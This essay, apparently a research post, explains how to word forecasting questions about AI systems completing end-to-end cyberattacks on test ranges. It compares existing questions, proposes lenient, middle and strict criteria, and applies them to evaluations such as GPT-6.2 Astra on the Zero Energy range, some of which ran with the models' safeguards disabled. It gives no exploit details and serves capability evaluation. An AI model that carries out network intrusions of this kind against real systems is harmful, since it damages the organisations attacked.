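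OpenAI was firmer about cyber in September, when it said that Astra meets the threshold, not just that it might. But the company was judging its own product by its own definition. If OpenAI changes the definition, a model could gain or lose the Critical label without any change in what it can do. The company also has commercial reasons to lean either way, because the label brings costly safeguards and delays but also advertises the model to security professionals.

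OpenAI rated its next specialist model "Critical" for cybersecurity, but that label may reveal little about complete attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that it helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. These figures are impressive, but people were using the model, and neither figure measures its ability to get through a company's network.

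The yes-or-no answer to a forecasting question can depend on which event the question names. In July 2026, one person might have bet that OpenAI would declare a model Critical by the end of the year, and another that a model would complete an attack on a hardened range. The first person would have won on 1 September. The second would have had to wait until 1 December, and the result might still be in dispute because of the router.

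## Writing a forecasting question that resolves on a range result

People have been forecasting AI cyber attacks since at least May 2023, but the questions described here concern damage, benchmark scores or a developer's own ratings. A completed run on a range would not resolve any of them.

### Questions people have already asked

An early example appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. The wording doesn't specify who has to make the attribution or how many others have to agree.

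Other questions are also vague about AI's role. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a prediction-market copy of another Metaculus question, set a lower threshold for damage, at one death or $10 million of losses. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) required "an important causal role". As worded, both "important" phrases cover a model that ran the whole attack as well as one that wrote a convincing email.

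The most detailed criteria are in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered attacks on critical infrastructure before July 2026. Its 67 participants gave a final forecast of 4%, and the question resolved no. The criteria are precise about geography and damage. They list 19 countries, so an attack on Spain or Poland would not have counted, and they give examples of sufficient disruption, such as a service outage of at least two hours. They are much looser about AI. AI-written phishing messages could qualify as substantial use, and credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted" was enough proof. An attack in which people did nearly everything could therefore have resolved the question yes. Pure espionage did not count, although the question's background cites the GTG-1002 espionage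 campaign.

None of these questions measures uplift either, because an attack counts even if it would have succeeded without AI. A "no" resolution is weak evidence about capability, since attackers may have had a capable model and not used it, or used it without anyone noticing.

Questions about benchmarks are easier to resolve. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* covers 40 capture-the-flag challenges. It allows scaffolding as long as it gives the AI system no unfair advantage over people, and it names the organisation whose figures decide the answer. But the challenges are separate tasks, with no starting position in a network, no final objective and no defenders.

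A question based on a clear score can still be poor if the threshold is too close to the current best result. Forecasters in *UK Ransomware forecasts* considered whether any AI system would reach 30% on Cybench by August 2025. The best score at the time was 22.5%, so a system would have to solve 12 challenges instead of nine, and one forecaster said this could happen "by pure chance". Several also noticed that the public leaderboard did not seem to be updated regularly, so a system might pass the threshold without anybody recording it in time.

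A question can also resolve on the developer's own rating. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* covered whether OpenAI would rate a system Medium or higher for cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and the answer was yes. Anyone can check such an announcement, but OpenAI controls both the rating and the scale. Its April 2025 framework has only High and Critical levels for cyber, so a question about "Medium" could have lost its meaning partway through the year.

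Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, comes closer to a range question by forecasting whether an AI system could gain full control of the servers it runs on. This specifies a starting position and an objective, but a question that others must resolve needs several more clauses.

### The criterion, clause by clause

The question should first require a range of at least five machines. Otherwise, an attack on a single computer could count, such as the one in the operating-system test that OpenAI called an "end-to-end exploit". The remaining clauses cover the parts of range results that people dispute.

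| Clause | What it should state | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | Inside or outside the network, and with which logins | A run that starts inside doesn't test breaking in |
| Objective | A named domain to control, or named data to copy out | "Compromise" can mean two firewalls or the whole network |
| Planted path | Whether the range may have one | A planted path guarantees that a route exists |
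| Level of defence | Nobody, automated protection or an active defender | Most mistakes cost the attacker little on an unwatched network |
| Permitted help | Rules for the scaffold, hints, human intervention and safeguards | Enough help can amount to most of the attack |
| Runs and completion rate | The minimum number of runs and the share that must succeed | One success may be luck |
| Budget | The money or tokens available for each run | A low cap hides ability, while no cap admits attacks that few could afford |
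| Evaluator | Who may run the test | A company may profit from a particular result |
| Publication | Which facts the evaluator must make public | Nobody can check a clause without the relevant facts |
| Closing date | A date, a time zone, and whether the run or the report must meet it | Weeks can pass between a run and its publication |

The help clause has to specify whether safeguards can be disabled, because the Astra models ran on Zero Energy with theirs off. It should allow this if the question is about what the models can do, but require the public version if the question is about what a criminal with an ordinary account can do. In that case, no result on Zero Energy would count.

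A publication clause should ask for the outcome of every run, because summaries can be wrong. The abstract of *Synthetic APTs*, the June 2026 study with AI defenders, refers to ten enterprise runs in which attackers "achieve domain compromise". But in the body of the paper, Balassone and colleagues describe a run in which the attacker held only two firewalls. Anyone who resolved a question from the abstract would have counted too many domain compromises. An AI model also drafted the report on each run from the logs, though a human supervisor checked every draft.

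A question's closing date causes trouble more often than you might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked the institute's expert panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

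Zero Energy could have caused a similar argument. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the result on 1 December. If a question had a deadline of 30 November, its answer would depend on whether the deadline applied to the run or to the report. Applying it to the run and allowing 90 more days for publication is best, though forecasters then have to wait up to three months for a "no". The question should also state the time zone. The 2026 survey announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* closed at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", and a reader asked which time zone that meant.

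### Three versions

Suppose that all three of the following questions opened on 1 January 2025. The lenient version reads:

> Before 1 January 2027 (UTC), will an AI system complete at least one attack on a cyber range of at least five machines? The evaluator must state a starting position and a final objective that requires the attacker to move between machines. The range may have a planted path and need not have defenders. The system may use any scaffold, hints and budget, but nobody may direct it during the run. Anyone may run the test, and the evaluator's public statement that the system reached the objective is enough if it is published by 31 March 2027.

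The middle version requires repeated success and an evaluator with nothing to sell:

> Before 1 January 2027 (UTC), will an AI system succeed in at least half of ten or more runs on a single cyber range with at least five machines? Each run must start with no more access than an ordinary employee has, and succeeds if the system gains administrator control of a named domain or copies named data out of the network. The range may have a planted attack path and need not have defenders. The model version, scaffold, instructions and defences must stay the same in every run, and neither the scaffold nor the instructions may contain knowledge of this particular range. Nobody may intervene except to restart crashed equipment. The model's safeguards may be off. Any budget is acceptable if the evaluator publishes it or the number of tokens used. The evaluator must have no commercial interest in the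 model, the scaffold or the defender, and must publish by 31 March 2027 how many runs it started and how many succeeded.

The strict version is meant to represent a well-protected company:

> Will an AI system complete at least 15 of 20 runs before 1 January 2027 (UTC), with ten runs on each of two hardened ranges designed by different organisations? Each range must have at least five machines, no planted path, security updates less than 30 days old and all its intended protections working. A professional security team must watch every run, with permission to isolate machines and shut the attacker out. Each run must start outside the network, with no access or credentials, and end when the system has copied named data to a machine outside. The instruction may name the data but not its location. The middle version's rules on the scaffold, safeguards, intervention, consistency between runs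 and commercial interests apply on each range. No run may cost more than $10,000. A second organisation must inspect the ranges and the logs. The evaluator must publish the outcome of every run, including interrupted ones, by 31 March 2027.

With 15 successes in 20 runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is 53%, so the result would be good evidence that the system succeeds more often than not under those conditions. With 14 successes, the lower end is 48%. The strict version specifies a human team because AI defenders vary so much. In three of the 20 runs in *Synthetic APTs*, the defender never noticed the attacker.

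### How the five cases resolve

| Case | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incalmo, 2025 | Yes | No: the toolkit's attack library suited these networks, and its developers ran the test | No: planted paths and no defenders |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the toolkit, 2026 | Yes | No: two successes in five trials, run by Anthropic | No: a planted path and no defenders |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 2026 | Yes | No in April (3 of 10), yes in May (6 of 10) | No: it started inside, on an undefended range |
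| Astra on Zero Energy, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No: it started inside, and no security team was watching |
| *Synthetic APTs*, June 2026 | Yes | No: one run for each combination of attacker and defender, by a company that makes the scaffold | No: planted weaknesses and AI defenders |

The "yes" for Sonnet 4.5 under the lenient version depends on accepting Anthropic's word, because Anthropic's summary lists only "2+" of the 48 database files. If the lenient version required proof that the system took every file, the answer for Sonnet 4.5 would be unclear. The date of the first "yes" would stay the same, because Incalmo had already met the lenient version by June 2025.

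The middle version became true in May 2026, when AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had succeeded in six of ten runs. Changing one clause of the question can change that date or leave the question without one.

| Change to the middle version | First of the five cases to qualify | Date of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | May 2026 |
| 30% of runs is enough | Earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint | April 2026 |
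| At least 90% of runs must succeed | Both Astra models | 1 December 2026 |
| The range has no planted path | Both Astra models | 1 December 2026 |
| The attack starts outside the network | None | Not by December 2026 |
| An active defender watches every run | None | Not by December 2026 |

Two people could therefore agree on every published fact and still give dates 18 months apart for the first end-to-end attack, if one uses the lenient version and the other requires a range without a planted path. Much of the apparent disagreement about how fast AI is advancing in this field may come from such differences in definition.

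None of the five cases meets the strict version, and I know of no other result published by December 2026 that does. Zero Energy comes closest, but even without the router error, it would have lacked a security team and a second range, and some of its protections were off or out of date. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which is some reason to expect failures under the strict version. But this is much weaker evidence than failures in a test that met every clause.

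The strict version of the question may resolve "no" only because nobody has run the test. RAND argues that cyber evaluations need active defenders, but warns that such tests are significantly more complex and expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, 20 runs would take 308 hours, and a security team would have to be on duty throughout.

The probability is hard to interpret because it combines the chance that a qualifying test takes place with the chance that an AI system would pass it. Someone who puts these at 30% and 70% should forecast 21%, and so should someone who puts them at 70% and 30%, even though the second person thinks AI is much less likely to pass.

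It would be better to ask separately whether anyone will run the test and whether an AI system will pass if someone does. If nobody runs it, the second question is cancelled and the forecasters' work on it is wasted. Evaluators may also pay for such an expensive test only once they expect a model to pass, which would make passing look more likely than in a test run at a random time.

### Rules for disputes

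Even a careful question writer will not foresee everything that might happen, so someone with no stake in the answer should decide disputed cases. In the 2025 survey run with AI Futures Project, the staff member in charge of those decisions committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. If money is at stake, whoever decides disputed cases should not be allowed to forecast at all.

One such event is the discovery of a range error, like the one in Zero Energy's router, after a question has been settled. The question could include this clause: "Judge each run by the starting position and protections it actually had. Correct the answer if anyone documents a relevant error within 60 days of publication." The router error would not change the answer to the middle version, which allows a start inside the network, but it would turn a "yes" into a "no" if the question required a start outside.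 The clause delays every final answer by two months and does not correct answers for errors documented after that.

When a range is private, outsiders can't tell whether the network matched its description. Publishing the whole range would let them check, but it could also put the solution into later models' training data. As a compromise, the question could include this condition: "An organisation that did not build the range or run the test must inspect the working network and a sample of the logs, then publicly confirm each clause." The inspection has to cover the working network because a design review can't find a misconfigured router. This requirement adds expense and may exclude small research groups. People could also dispute whether the inspector is independent. The NCSC and AISI, for example, are separate bodies but both belong to the UK government.

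Evaluators also have little reason to keep testing models on a range that the best ones always solve. RAND expects ranges of passive, vulnerable systems to become saturated soon. Suppose a question asks whether any model will complete Cooling Tower in nine of ten runs by the end of 2027. The best result in May 2026 was three of ten. If AISI retires the range after a model completes it in eight runs, later models might be able to pass easily, but the answer would still be "no" because nobody had tested them. The writer could add a rule that cancels the question if nobody publishes a test on this range in the six months before the deadline, unless a model has already qualified. However, this rule would remove the questions on which progress was fastest, making forecasters' record look less informative about rapid progress than it should.

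An evaluator may complete a test but withhold the details because they would help attackers. A forecasting question should therefore not require exploit code or a route through a network. It can instead accept "a signed public statement that answers every clause yes or no and gives the number of runs". Evaluators could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. If they released the report years later, readers could use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been altered. Until then, forecasters have to trust the evaluator, because the fingerprint can't show that the report is true. Accepting a signed statement also doesn't help if a government keeps the whole test secret, and the question may then resolve "no" even though the capability exists.

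A range may change while the question is open. According to Mathur, the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions. In May 2026, AISI also announced enhancements to its existing ranges and the addition of active defences, so a question that names a range without a version could soon refer to several networks of very different difficulty. The simplest clause to add is "Only the version in use on the day this question opened counts." For a question opened on 1 December, that would keep the router error in the test. A writer who wants the improved network can wait for AISI to describe it, or can define the required features and leave out the name. The second option keeps the question useful after a redesign, but people may disagree about whether the new network has those features.

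### Early answers and real danger

Questions that resolve early and clearly tend to be about things evaluators can arrange, such as one completed run on a small network. They can show within months whether forecasters are underestimating or overestimating the pace of progress. For instance, AI Futures Project reports that progress on Cybench in 2025 was faster than the survey's combined forecast. But most people care more about whether AI will cause more thefts, outages and ransom payments, and the answer to a lenient range question is weak evidence about that.

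Questions about harm are closer to what people care about, but their answers depend on more than AI's ability to break into networks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These losses include fraud that involves no intrusion, and many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. Losses could therefore reach $70 billion even if AI never broke into a company network. They could also stay low because defenders improved as fast as attackers. Such a question also resolves years too late to help a company decide what to protect now.

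GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* starts from the same gap, asking what companies' cyber test results "imply about the overall risk from cyberattacks". A stricter range question narrows the gap by adding some obstacles that real attackers face. But each added clause gives people another point to dispute and makes it less likely that anyone will run a qualifying test.

The strictest wording isn't always the best guide to a company's risk, because companies differ. The engineering firm has no IT staff on duty after six, so it shouldn't be reassured by the "no" on the strict version, which assumes a security team. The middle version describes its network at night much better, and the answer to that version has been "yes" since May 2026. The same "yes" is much less informative for a bank whose security team works through the night, so for the bank the strict version is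 worth waiting for.
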